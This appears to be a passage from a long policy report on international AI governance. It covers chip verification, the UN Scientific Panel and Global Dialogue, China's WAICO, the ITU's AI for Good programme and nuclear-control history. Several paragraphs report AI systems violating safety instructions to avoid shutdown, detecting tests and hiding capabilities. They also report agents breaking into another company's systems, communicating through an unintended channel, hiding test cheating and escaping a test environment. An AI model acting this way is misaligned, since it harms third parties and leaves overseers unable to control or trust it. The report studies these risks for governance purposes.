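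The 10,000 hidden chips might then occupy ten buildings that draw 1 MW each. Satellites would help little, and inspectors would have far more candidates to check. A registry would work as before, since it tracks chips rather than buildings, and a project with ten sites needs more people who might reveal it. If several companies each lent a small share of their declared chips to a secret run, inspectors who sampled one company at a time could easily miss the run. Shavit proposes sampling all the world's chips as a single pool, which would require many more inspections.

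### Released models and gains after training

After training, the numbers inside the model, called its weights, can be copied like any other file. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and modify them. Thieves could also publish a model that its developer meant to keep secret.

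Nobody can reliably recall a published model. Shavit accepts that people could copy its weights undetectably and run it on consumer hardware. He considers it unacceptable to police this, because doing so would mean monitoring what individuals do on their own computers. Chip controls therefore have to work before the weights are released. After release, they can still limit how many copies someone runs at once, but this offers little protection against harmful uses that need only one copy rather than thousands.

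People can also make a model more capable after its main training. They can train it further on a narrow task, connect it to other software or run it for longer on each problem. Further training often takes a small fraction of the original compute, and the other two methods may involve no training, so a limit on the main training run would miss these gains. Of the four proposals with numerical limits that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two have rules on further training. The MIRI draft sets a separate cap on it, and ControlAI's earlier plan would require a licence for changes that increase a model's capability.

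The checks that Baker and colleagues propose would cover both the training and the use of models, but only when either occupied thousands of chips for months. They doubt that any agreement could hold back a particular capability indefinitely, because chips become more numerous and algorithms more efficient. They think inspectors should concentrate on the newest and largest systems, so that governments can understand what those systems can do and prepare defences before others catch up. If governments needed more time, they could also limit chip production.

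## The UN's scientific panel and Global Dialogue on AI

Governments would have to authorise any international inspection of chips and data centres, and the United Nations is the only forum where nearly all of them meet. In June 2023 António Guterres, its Secretary-General, said he favoured an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but added that only the member states could create one. So far they have created a scientific panel and an annual conference, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, neither of which can set limits on AI or inspect data centres.

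### From an advisory body to a resolution

Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in October 2023, with 39 members from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, came out in September 2024. The report found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a training network, a global fund, a framework for data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat.

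*Governing AI for Humanity*, the 2024 report of the UN's advisory body on AI, considered an international AI agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It said governments might need a stronger institution with powers to monitor, verify and enforce if the risks of AI became more serious and more concentrated. It set no measurable threshold for creating one.

Governments took up the panel and the dialogue within days, when the General Assembly promised both in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology adopted on 22 September 2024. Settling the details took another 11 months. Resolution 79/325, of 26 August 2025, established the two bodies and limited them to non-military uses of AI. Human control of military decisions, which Bessent says Trump and Xi agreed on in Shenzhen, is therefore outside their remit. The restriction probably made the resolution easier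 to adopt, but an inspectorate like the IAEA, which looks for military use, could hardly work under it.

### Who sits on the Scientific Panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members. More than 2,600 people were candidates, according to the UN (2026). Guterres drew up the list, and the General Assembly appointed the members to three-year terms in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may come from the same country. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize.

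In the Assembly, 117 countries voted for the appointments, and the United States and Paraguay voted against. An American diplomat called the Panel an overreach of the UN's mandate, but its members include two Americans, along with two Chinese members.

The Panel has to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", according to the UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Its members could describe what a limit on training would achieve, but they may not tell governments to adopt one. They work from existing research and have no right to test a company's models. This matters because, according to the report, even government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share.

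In *Governing AI for Humanity*, the case for a stronger agency depends on how serious and how concentrated the risks become. The Panel can supply evidence on both points. It estimates, for example, that 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters is in the United States and 15% is in China. Governments would still decide whether to create an agency.

### What the Panel has found about loss of control

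The Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the Assembly appointed it. The report lists AGI and superintelligence among the things people have meant by "AI", but its warnings about control concern AI agents. The Panel finds that the risk of losing control grows significantly as developers give systems more freedom to act, and that present methods of oversight can't manage this risk. A model may behave well because it has detected a test, or may hide what it can do. In laboratory experiments, AI systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

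Agents can also speed up the work of building better agents. On one set of research-engineering tasks, they outperformed human researchers on tasks that took up to two hours but did worse on those that took eight. The Panel treats these results as a minimum, since newer models are more capable. Some leading developers hold back models that exceed a risk threshold, but each developer sets its own threshold and decides whether a model exceeds it, with no standard test or outside check.

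In September the Panel followed up with a brief on the OpenAI agents that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an internal tool not designed for communication between them, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. They also hid attempts to cheat in their cybersecurity tests.

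The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In the UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue that goal and an environment that allows it. All three were present in a real system that summer. The Panel does not predict a severe loss of control, but it does not treat the uncertainty as evidence of safety either. It suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, which at the UN is mainly the Security Council's responsibility.

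The Panel published a brief two months after OpenAI's disclosure, which is fast for a UN body. Outsiders have questioned the Panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, note that the Panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but does not disclose amounts, conditions or its members' declarations of interests. They stress that this is not evidence of capture. They also object that the Panel relies heavily on developers' assessments of their own models after warning against doing so. They add that it presents a smooth consensus although its mandate includes recording disagreement.

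In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) makes the more serious allegation that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. Governments that dislike the Panel's findings could use such ties as a reason to ignore it, even though the ties would not prove any finding wrong.

### The Geneva Dialogue

The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside the AI for Good summit. Roberto Viola, speaking for the European Union in the EEAS's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), called it the first dedicated meeting of all UN members on AI governance. The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, chaired the meeting, and four UN offices provided the secretariat. Governments, companies and other groups submitted more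 than 1,500 written contributions.

Reported attendance ranges from 2,200 to over 4,200. The co-chairs told a civil society meeting that 2,200 participants came from over 100 countries, although Tammsaar had told reporters there were more than 4,000. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives over 3,000, including delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers. The EEAS's *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* gives over 4,200. Some counts may include people who registered but did not attend, or who came for the events next door. On either country count, most of the UN's 193 members probably took part.

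The General Assembly had prescribed seven topics, which the co-chairs merged into four themes. Their summary, published by the UN's digital technology office (UN ODET) as *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists four areas of emerging convergence that do not quite match those themes.

| Theme of the Dialogue | Area of convergence |
|---|---|
| **AI opportunities and implications** | AI holds promise for development if countries weigh the risks and build capacity |
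| **Bridging AI divides** | Gaps in computing power, data and skills require sustained investment and cooperation |
| **Safe, secure and trustworthy AI** | None of its own |
| **Human rights** | Governments and developers must protect rights, above all children's, throughout AI's life cycle |
| **No separate theme** | No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a place to convene |

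None of the four areas of convergence in the co-chairs' summary mentions AGI, a limit on development or a means of verification. Safety is the only theme without an area of its own, perhaps because governments agreed on it least. The summary is the co-chairs' own account of the discussion and is not binding. There was little time to negotiate anything firmer. The programme scheduled two of the themes for the same two hours on the first day, according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

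In the UN's *Media stakeout* (2026), an AFP reporter asked what concrete results to expect. López replied that the summary and the Panel's report would be the basis for "common understandings" that governments would decide on in 2027. She also mentioned an AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and organisations list their projects and look for partners. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, said work on a global AI fund would continue before the next Dialogue but could not say how large the fund would be. Tammsaar said that "we cannot stop" AI but that governments could manage it.

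The Dialogue specifies only who takes part, the last of the five questions that describe an arms control agreement. Unlike the Baruch Plan and the Iran deal, it includes nearly everyone, but participants are not asked to give anything up. It meets again in New York in May 2027, and the UN (2026) expects the Panel's first comprehensive report that year.

Civil society groups mostly welcomed the Dialogue and asked for more substance. The next day, 180 people attended a meeting in Geneva, described in the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Participants wanted to know how the agenda had been set, and asked for more than symbolic inclusion of poorer countries. Some of their proposals went further than the official summary. These included "AI redlines" (uses and capabilities to be forbidden) and a principle that AI must remain controllable, according to the Initiative's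 *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress in its *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

### September in New York

Limits and verification came up more directly at the General Assembly that September. On 21 September, a group of 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must remain under human control and indicated that an independent supervisory body was needed. According to dpa-AFX, Guterres welcomed the declaration and noted a call for governments to explore an institution that could set standards, "enable verification" and bring states together when AI crossed capability thresholds. Such an institution would be close to what he had favoured in 2023 and to the agency his advisory body had deferred. But the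 call was only to explore it, and the 22 countries make up about a ninth of the UN's members.

The next day, in his farewell address to world leaders, Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will oversee the New York Dialogue. Emmanuel Macron of France and Alexander Stubb of Finland also pressed for stronger controls. Trump told the same meeting that he "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (Arab News).

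On 23 September, Altman, Amodei, Bengio and Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue briefed the Security Council, which had first met on the risks of AI in 2023. Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common standards for testing models, a system for notifying other countries of serious incidents, and ways for states to verify each other's commitments, according to Zee News' *‘Too powerful, too intimidating’*.

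A ban on AI-made biological weapons might be one of the easier places to start. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already forbids the weapons themselves, though it has no inspectors, and Trump told the General Assembly in 2025 that he wanted an AI system to help verify compliance. But because such a ban would restrict only one use of AI, anyone could comply with it while training a model of any size. It would do little about loss of control, the other danger Amodei described.

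The speakers disagreed about the race between companies. Altman said companies had slowed down on their own before and would do so again. Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control* reports that Bengio told the Council the race "is not a law of nature" and that companies had chosen it. Both statements are hard to reconcile with the 1,200 AI workers' argument that no company could slow down alone. If Altman is right, governments can ask more of companies without waiting for a treaty.

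Delangue, whose company the agents had attacked, was more worried about power concentrating in a few companies and countries. He defended open models as a remedy and criticised "fear-based narratives", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). That remedy conflicts with any limit that depends on controlling who can run the most capable models. The Council's members disagreed about how to respond.

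Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, thought the week's speeches fell short. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Aguirre (2026) called on every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that fail basic safety requirements from its market. Countries could do this without the Security Council and its vetoes. The threat of losing customers might also influence American companies, whatever the US government thinks of the UN. But a small country acting alone would probably just lose access to the products.

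In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Consistent with that position, the United States voted against the Panel five months later. The Panel only assesses evidence, but the administration treats it as a step towards global control.

### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

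China has supported the UN process and is also building its own organisation. It proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, ten days after the Dialogue opened. WAICO is not a UN body, but Guterres attended the ceremony, as Gokce (2026) reports in *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*. At a conference the next day, Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi had launched in 2023, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

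By November the organisation had 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026; Brasil de Fato, *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial*, 2026). The Russian government accepted the agreement later that month. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so the organisation's legal status remains unclear.

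WAICO's members plan to share technology and experience, coordinate national strategies and help developing countries build their own AI. The IAEA has similar promotional functions, but it also has inspectors, which WAICO lacks. No member of the G7 or the European Union was among the 29 original signatories, as The Business Times' *Waico* notes. The organisation could still influence which models and standards much of the global South adopts, but it could not supervise the largest American training runs, and its published aims do not suggest that it would supervise Chinese ones.

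### Assessing evidence and inspecting sites

People often compare the Scientific Panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which governments set up in 1988. The IPCC reviews published research and reports what scientists know and how confident they are. It does not measure countries' emissions or check whether countries have kept their promises. Checking promises is closer to the IAEA's work.

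| | IPCC | Scientific Panel on AI | IAEA safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence** | Published research | Existing research and reports | Declarations, measurements and samples |
| **Right to enter sites** | None | None | Yes, under each state's agreement |
| **Who approves the findings** | Governments approve the summary line by line | The Panel | Agency staff report; the Board decides on breaches |
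| **Question it can answer** | What is happening to the climate? | What can AI do, and what are the risks? | Has this state diverted nuclear material? |

Governments approve IPCC summaries line by line, which slows the panel down and lets them soften its wording. Tucker and colleagues call this the IPCC's most serious independence problem and ask whether the AI Panel will face similar pressure. So far, the AI Panel's members say they had full discretion over their report. The drawback is that no government has accepted the findings, whereas a government that has approved an IPCC summary finds it harder to dispute the science later.

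The argument for starting with scientific assessment is that governments must agree on which capabilities are dangerous, and on some measurable sign of them, before they can write a limit or train inspectors to check it. The advisory body's interim report of December 2023 followed a similar order, arranging the possible functions of an international AI regime from softer to harder, with scientific assessment at one end and binding rules at the other. Climate diplomacy also began with assessment. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, governments signed a framework convention in 1992, and the first binding emissions targets followed in 1997.

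Governments have not always followed that order. In 1987 they agreed to cut production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, before scientists had firmly established that these caused the hole over Antarctica. They then tightened the limits as regular assessments came in. With AI, by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it, a problem the Panel calls an "evidence dilemma". If AI followed the climate timetable of seven years from first report to first binding target, the target would come in 2033.

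Agreement among scientists may not lead to agreement among governments. In September 1946, a scientific committee of the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which included Soviet members, unanimously found no technical reason to think that effective control of atomic energy was impossible, but the negotiations failed. In 1958, American, British, Soviet and other experts spent seven weeks in Geneva working out how to detect nuclear tests, and designed a network of about 170 monitoring posts on land. The test-ban talks still stalled over inspections.

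The experts of 1946 and 1958 were asked whether a ban could be checked. The Scientific Panel has so far written about what AI can do and how it might escape control, but not about that question. In a later brief, it could examine how large a training run must be for outsiders to detect it, and how long detection would take. This would not prescribe a policy, but it would help the countries that asked in September for an institution to "enable verification" understand what verification would involve.

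## AI for Good: its origin, organisation and output

The first Global Dialogue met in the same Geneva convention centre as the summit of AI for Good, a programme run by the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). AI for Good promotes uses of AI that could help with health, farming, education and disasters, above all in developing countries. It holds summits, works on standards, provides training, and runs competitions and online talks.

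### From one summit to a week of events

The ITU organised the first summit in June 2017 with the XPRIZE Foundation, an American organisation that runs prize competitions for inventors. In *Together for AI for Good*, the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin (2026), recalled that the founders believed AI, used responsibly, could help solve problems such as hunger, disease and climate change. They did not start from the question of how to control the technology.

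The July 2026 summit was the seventh, not counting 2020 to 2022, when the pandemic moved the programme online. More than 12,000 people from 177 countries came to Geneva that week, according to the ITU's *AI for Good and WSIS Forum 2026 close with global push* (2026). That total includes the WSIS Forum, a long-running UN conference on digital development, so attendance at the summit alone was lower.

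The two events of 2025 drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries. Ministers came from 100 countries, and more than half of the ministers represented developing countries, according to the ITU's *Geneva becomes world's capital of AI in July* (2026). But only 21% of all participants that year came from developing countries, according to an AI for Good briefing.

### Who runs it, and with what powers

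European governments founded the ITU in 1865 to connect their telegraph networks. It now has 194 member states and more than 1,000 other members, including companies and universities. Its strongest legal powers concern radio. A treaty commits member states to its Radio Regulations, which divide up the spectrum and protect registered satellites from interference. But even here the ITU can't impose penalties. In 2024 its Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop disrupting European satellites but could not force it to.

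The ITU has no such treaty for AI. Its member states adopted their first resolution on AI in 2022, and limited the agency's work to AI related to telecommunications and digital technology. The ITU can write technical standards, called Recommendations, but companies don't have to follow them unless a government makes them compulsory. An ITU article published on eTrade for all describes the international standards system as "voluntary consensus-based".

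Voluntary standards sometimes spread almost everywhere. Telephone numbers and the digital certificates that web browsers use to check that a site is genuine both follow ITU standards. Companies adopted these standards because a phone network or website that ignored them would be cut off from its customers. A standard that lets AI agents from different companies recognise each other might spread for the same reason. A standard that slowed training would probably have to be required by law, because no company wants to slow down alone.

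More than 50 UN bodies are partners in AI for Good. They contribute expertise in their fields and run joint projects with the ITU, such as one on food with the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Food Programme and the UN's fund for farming in poor countries. They also report their own AI work to the ITU's catalogue, *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which includes entries from the IAEA and the organisation that monitors nuclear tests. In 2024 the catalogue listed more than 400 projects by 47 agencies. The AI for Good briefing counts more than 785 activities by 55 UN entities on a newer website, though the increase may partly reflect better reporting.

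The Swiss government co-convenes the summit, and sponsors help pay for it. In March 2026 the ITU listed Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, an Abu Dhabi government research centre that builds AI models, as "diamond" sponsors. Ministries from South Korea and Japan were one level down, followed by the accountancy firm EY and the publisher Wiley. Google, Lenovo and TikTok were among the "networking partners". The list gives no amounts, so it doesn't show how far the summit depends on companies that develop AI. The ITU also introduced an entrance fee that year, but governments, UN agencies, civil society groups and children could still attend free.

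### What it has produced

AI for Good's output ranges from technical papers to a film festival. The table lists what the ITU has announced or counted and, separately, any sign in the ITU's own accounts that someone has used the results.

| Output | Announced or counted | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| **Standards database** | More than 870 standards and technical documents | None given |
| **Papers on deepfakes** | A survey of standards and a policy guide with checklists for regulators | None given |
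| **Health focus group** | Methods for testing medical AI | The World Health Organization drew on its work for guidance in 2023 |
| **Focus group on AI agents** | Launched in July 2026 | Too early |
| **AI Skills Coalition** | 70 partners, over 200 courses in 13 languages | No count of people who completed a course |
| **Start-up contest** | More than 1,000 applications, over 200 chosen to pitch | None given |
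| **Programming contests** | More than 100 contests with 15,000 participants | Over 200 open-source programs published |
| **Collection of AI uses** | 234 submitted from 32 countries, 160 selected | Described as real uses, without measured results |

Nearly all of these figures measure activity. The ITU's briefing cites no independent evaluation of any of the programmes, so readers cannot tell from it whether a start-up that won a contest survived or a course changed how an official regulates AI.

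The standards database covered five organisations when ITU (2025) launched it and seven by July 2026, according to Seizo Onoe, who runs the ITU's standards bureau, in *AI for Good 2026* (Onoe, 2026). Other bodies wrote many of its 870 documents, so they should not all be credited to AI for Good. The database makes a modest but useful contribution by helping engineers find existing standards and avoid duplicating them.

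In July 2025 the ITU said the AI Skills Coalition aimed to teach AI skills to 10,000 people that year, with an emphasis on developing countries. In her speech a year later, Bogdan-Martin gave the numbers of partners, courses and languages but did not say whether the coalition had met its target. She said the ITU was also training thousands of students and teachers with Google and the musician will.i.am, starting in five countries.

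One of Bogdan-Martin's examples better illustrates what the contests can do. A pregnant woman who asks a chatbot about swollen legs in English will probably get a warning about pre-eclampsia, a complication that kills more than 70,000 mothers a year. If she asks in Kiswahili, the chatbot may tell her not to worry, because many models work poorly in African languages. Israel Adegoke, an engineer in Lagos, built a speech recognition system for health questionnaires in Kiswahili that runs offline on cheap devices. It won a contest organised by the ITU and Zindi, a company that runs data-science competitions. The design suits the problem, but Bogdan-Martin did not mention a clinic that uses it yet.

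### Focus groups, from health to AI agents

A focus group is the ITU's first step towards a standard. Anyone with relevant expertise may join, including non-members of the ITU. The group writes definitions, surveys existing work and proposes designs, then hands its reports to one of the ITU's permanent study groups, which decides whether to draft a Recommendation. Earlier focus groups on AI covered health, farming, disasters, self-driving cars and self-managing telephone networks.

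The health group has the strongest record of the five, because an institution other than the ITU used its work. The ITU and the World Health Organization (WHO) ran the group from 2018 to 2023, and its members worked on ways to test medical AI on data that the developers had not seen. The WHO drew on the group's work in its October 2023 advice on regulating AI in health, although this advice is not binding either. The two agencies have since continued the work through a permanent initiative with the UN's intellectual property organisation.

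On 9 July 2026 the ITU (2026) announced a focus group on trust and identity for people and AI agents. This is the AI for Good output that comes closest to addressing the problem of controlling AI. The ITU wants people to keep meaningful control when agents carry out financial transactions or operate critical infrastructure. The planned results include common definitions, a way for agents to prove their identity and whom they are acting for, and security tests that continue after an agent enters service.

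Amir Banifatemi, one of the group's two chairs, helped start the 2017 summit when he worked for XPRIZE. Debora Comparin, the other chair, said the world needed common foundations before agents began to negotiate and make decisions for people. The group reports to Study Group 17, which handles security standards and has reorganised much of its work around AI. The study group added a line of work on AI security in April and approved the focus group in June, according to ITU-T SG17's *Update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026).

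An identity standard could have helped with part of the problem that OpenAI's runaway agents caused that summer. If websites turned away agents without valid credentials, a runaway agent could use fewer sites, and its victims could trace it to its owner more quickly. But an agent that is already breaking into computers might steal somebody else's credentials. The standard also would not stop an agent from leaving its test environment, because that depends on the developer's security.

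The group scheduled its first meeting for November 2026 in Paris and its second for January 2027 in Geneva. The ITU is starting with a focus group "rather than a rulebook", as The Next Web (2026) observed. Arnaud Taddei, who chairs Study Group 17, said it would move swiftly but take time to get the foundations right. At the 2025 summit, Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, had wanted standards as rigorous as the International Organization for Standardization's but "in a much shorter timeline", according to Acosta in *Governing advanced AI in practice*.

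### The Ten Pillars

AI for Good added governance to its programme in 2024, when it held its first AI Governance Day. On 10 July 2025 the ITU and 53 UN entities held a larger meeting, the AI Governance Dialogue, which was separate from the UN's Global Dialogue a year later. Majed Al Mesmar, a regulator from the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, chaired the 2025 meeting and summarised the discussion in ten "pillars".

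The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) begins by asking governments to move from declarations to practical measures. It also calls for everyone affected by the rules to help shape them, and for more openness about how AI systems work. Two of its pillars concern inclusion and training for countries that lag behind. Others cover AI's use of energy and water, its application in fields such as health, technical standards and audits, and compatible national rules.

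The ninth pillar, "Governance of Compute and Models", is the closest to the arms control proposals, though it sets no limit on training and does not mention inspection. Al Mesmar and Bouverot write that governing computing power and large models becomes more important as the models grow more capable. They call for access to computing power, thorough risk assessments and ways to hold developers accountable. A limit on training would restrict the use of compute, whereas they mainly want more people to have it. The two aims can coexist, since most countries could use far more compute without coming near any proposed limit.

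The two chairs describe the text as their own vision, based on the discussion. Governments did not negotiate it or vote on it. The ITU later suggested that it could be "a valuable input" for the UN's Global Dialogue, but the General Assembly set that meeting's topics itself. Some of the same ideas came up there in 2026, but they were common at the UN long before the pillars, so the overlap doesn't show that the pillars had much influence.

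### The Global Commission

In July 2026 the ITU added a body with better-known members, the AI for Good Global Commission. President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, chair it, and Bogdan-Martin is vice-chair. It has 44 founding members, including the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, according to allAfrica's *Kagame Named Co-Chair of New Global Commission On Ai* (2026).

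At least five companies that develop AI models are represented on the commission. Axios' *UN launches "AI for Good" commission* (2026) names Jack Clark of Anthropic, Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere, Andy Jassy of Amazon, Brad Smith of Microsoft and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Anthropic and Cohere earn their money mainly from models, while the other three earn much more from software, cloud computing, chips or online shopping. Axios' partial list does not include OpenAI, Google or any Chinese company. Compare the Cloud's *ITU and Salesforce unite 44 world leaders in new AI commission* also lists members who run businesses that mainly use AI or provide the networks for it, such as FedEx, Vodafone and the ride-hailing company Grab.

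The AI for Good Global Commission has three themes, listed on its *About Us* page as trust, access and impact. Under "trust", members will examine what kind of intervention would make AI development responsible without holding back innovation. "Access" covers infrastructure and skills, especially in developing countries. Under "impact", members will choose problems that AI could help solve and seek commitments from governments and companies. They plan to meet once a year, at the summit, and issue calls to action.

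The ITU modelled the Commission on the Broadband Commission, which it set up with UNESCO in 2010. That body had no authority over governments or phone companies either, but it set numerical targets, including one for the price of a basic connection as a share of income, and published countries' progress towards them. An AI commission could set comparable targets, for example for the number of countries able to test a powerful model or the time a company takes to report a serious incident.

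At its first meeting, on 8 July, members called for urgent action on trust, fair access and practical uses of AI, according to the ITU. Benioff had told Axios beforehand that they would concentrate on infrastructure, safety, and faster progress in health, education, food and disaster response. The ITU's account does not mention the coordinated pause that Clark's company had raised a month earlier, and it reports no commitment by any company to change how it trains or releases models.

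Axios thought the Commission might have the most success in bringing AI to people without internet access, whom the ITU estimates at 2.2 billion. That would suit its members, since phone companies and ministers can extend networks without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is.

### AGI and control on the agenda

The 2026 summit had 14 themes: work, creativity, food, health, the environment, policy, skills, standards, frontier technologies, mobility, innovation, quantum technology, robotics and AI infrastructure. None named AGI, superintelligence or loss of control. Individual sessions came closer, covering the security of AI agents and how to test models. The *Strategic Overview*, the founding document of the AI for Good Global Commission, doesn't mention AGI or loss of control either, though it asks how societies should respond to unintended consequences and what happens when a few companies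 hold most of the computing power.

Speakers have raised the subject more directly. Bogdan-Martin told the 2026 summit that agents might soon build other agents with little or no human oversight. She said some people warned that the next AI system could be the last one humanity could control. She urged people to use their own judgement, learn skills and work on standards, "Not to fear AI. But to shape it." This advice is more useful to individuals deciding how to use AI than to a government that wants to know what a foreign company is training.

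The most specific discussion was on the 2025 panel where Meserole spoke. Brian Tse, who runs the Chinese AI safety company Concordia AI, listed loss of control among four kinds of risk and recommended precautions even if it was improbable at the time. Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing called for research to establish red lines, thresholds and warning systems, and proposed a five-stage process of testing, auditing, verification, monitoring and mitigation. Two speakers from China had therefore proposed most of the parts of an arms control agreement at a UN event, but they spoke as experts and their proposals committed no government.

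The ITU's *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) contains more on AGI than the summit programme. It devotes three of its roughly 90 pages' paragraphs to AGI and existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent global disaster. It defines AGI as AI that can perform the full range of cognitive tasks, not just most of them. It cites Demis Hassabis's estimate that AGI is five to ten years away, and a 2023 survey in which nearly 3,000 researchers gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2047.

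The ITU takes no side on loss of control, reporting that some experts find such scenarios implausible and others rank them with pandemics and nuclear war. But because tests can't reliably rule out dangerous abilities, it recommends requiring developers to produce a "safety case", a reasoned demonstration that the remaining risk is acceptable. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. The Ten Pillars, which the same report reproduces, call only for risk assessments.

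In the report's chapter on the pillars, the ITU calls compute a measurable bottleneck and describes ways to govern it, including oversight thresholds and licences for large training runs, and registries of high-risk systems. It presents the licences and registries as proposals, and does not say how large a run would have to be before oversight began. It also lists shared computing facilities that would give more people access.

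The ITU devotes two paragraphs to verification, explaining that outsiders might need to confirm the details of a training run, the results of safety tests and the amount of compute a developer used. It compares this with verification in arms control and climate agreements, and argues that verification will be essential for turning "voluntary principles into credible, coordinated action". The section relies on a brief by the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers. The ITU also thanks Robert Trager and his team at Oxford for their help with the 2025 Governance Dialogue. Trager later worked on the Oxford study that proposed neutral data centres for AI inspections.

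## How far AI for Good is a first step towards controlling AGI

Two meetings in Geneva in the 1950s were early steps towards nuclear control, and they are useful standards for judging AI for Good because governments acted soon after each. In 1955 scientists from both sides of the Cold War exchanged research on peaceful uses of atomic energy, and 14 months later governments adopted the IAEA's Statute. In 1958 a much smaller group worked out how to detect nuclear tests, before the nuclear powers had agreed to ban them. Governments opened test-ban talks ten weeks later.

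### Sharing the science in 1955

In December 1954 the UN General Assembly backed an international atomic agency and, in the same resolution, called for a scientific conference, which took place from 8 to 20 August 1955. According to the IAEA's *The Geneva Conference*, 1,428 people took part, and 38 governments submitted 1,067 papers on subjects from reactor design to prospecting for uranium.

Soviet scientists had not attended a scientific meeting abroad since the war, according to Fischer's history of the IAEA. Time's *The Atomic Future* quotes the senior American expert, Willard Libby, as saying that "now everybody feels he can talk freely". Governments competed to declassify their research. France published its method of extracting plutonium from used reactor fuel, the step India needed for its 1974 test. Only bomb design and uranium enrichment stayed secret.

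The mood at the conference was too optimistic. Homi Bhabha, the Indian physicist who presided, expected scientists to find a way of controlling nuclear fusion within two decades. Whitmann, the conference's secretary-general, later conceded in *Assessment of the First Conference* that enthusiasts had expected cheap nuclear power too soon. He also noticed that engineers kept know-how from potential competitors. The conference served American foreign policy too. Krige, in *Atoms for Peace, Scientific Internationalism and Scientific Intelligence*, places it in a Cold War campaign to win "hearts and minds".

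After the conference, experts from the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Canada and Czechoslovakia met to discuss safeguards. Fischer calls this the first serious discussion of nuclear controls since the early days of the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An American memo, *Report for Atomic Energy Commission*, describes talks about guarding nuclear material and accounting for it. The Soviet experts offered nothing of substance and seemed to dislike the idea of an agency. But two participants recommended working out how much diverted material would be dangerous, and the IAEA later set such a threshold, called the "significant quantity".

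The conference deserves only part of the credit. It improved relations between the experts, but the Soviet Union had agreed in July, before the conference opened, to join the negotiations on the agency and to help study its safeguards.

### Working out the checks in 1958

The 1958 meeting grew out of a dispute between the United States, which wanted a working system of checks before it would sign a test ban, and the Soviet Union, which wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower suggested that experts study the checks. Nikita Khrushchev objected that experts could not settle a political question, but he accepted in May.

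The conference met in UN rooms from 1 July to 21 August, but the UN did not sponsor it (Richards and Zavales 1996, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*). Eight countries sent experts, though Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* describes the conference as in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West.

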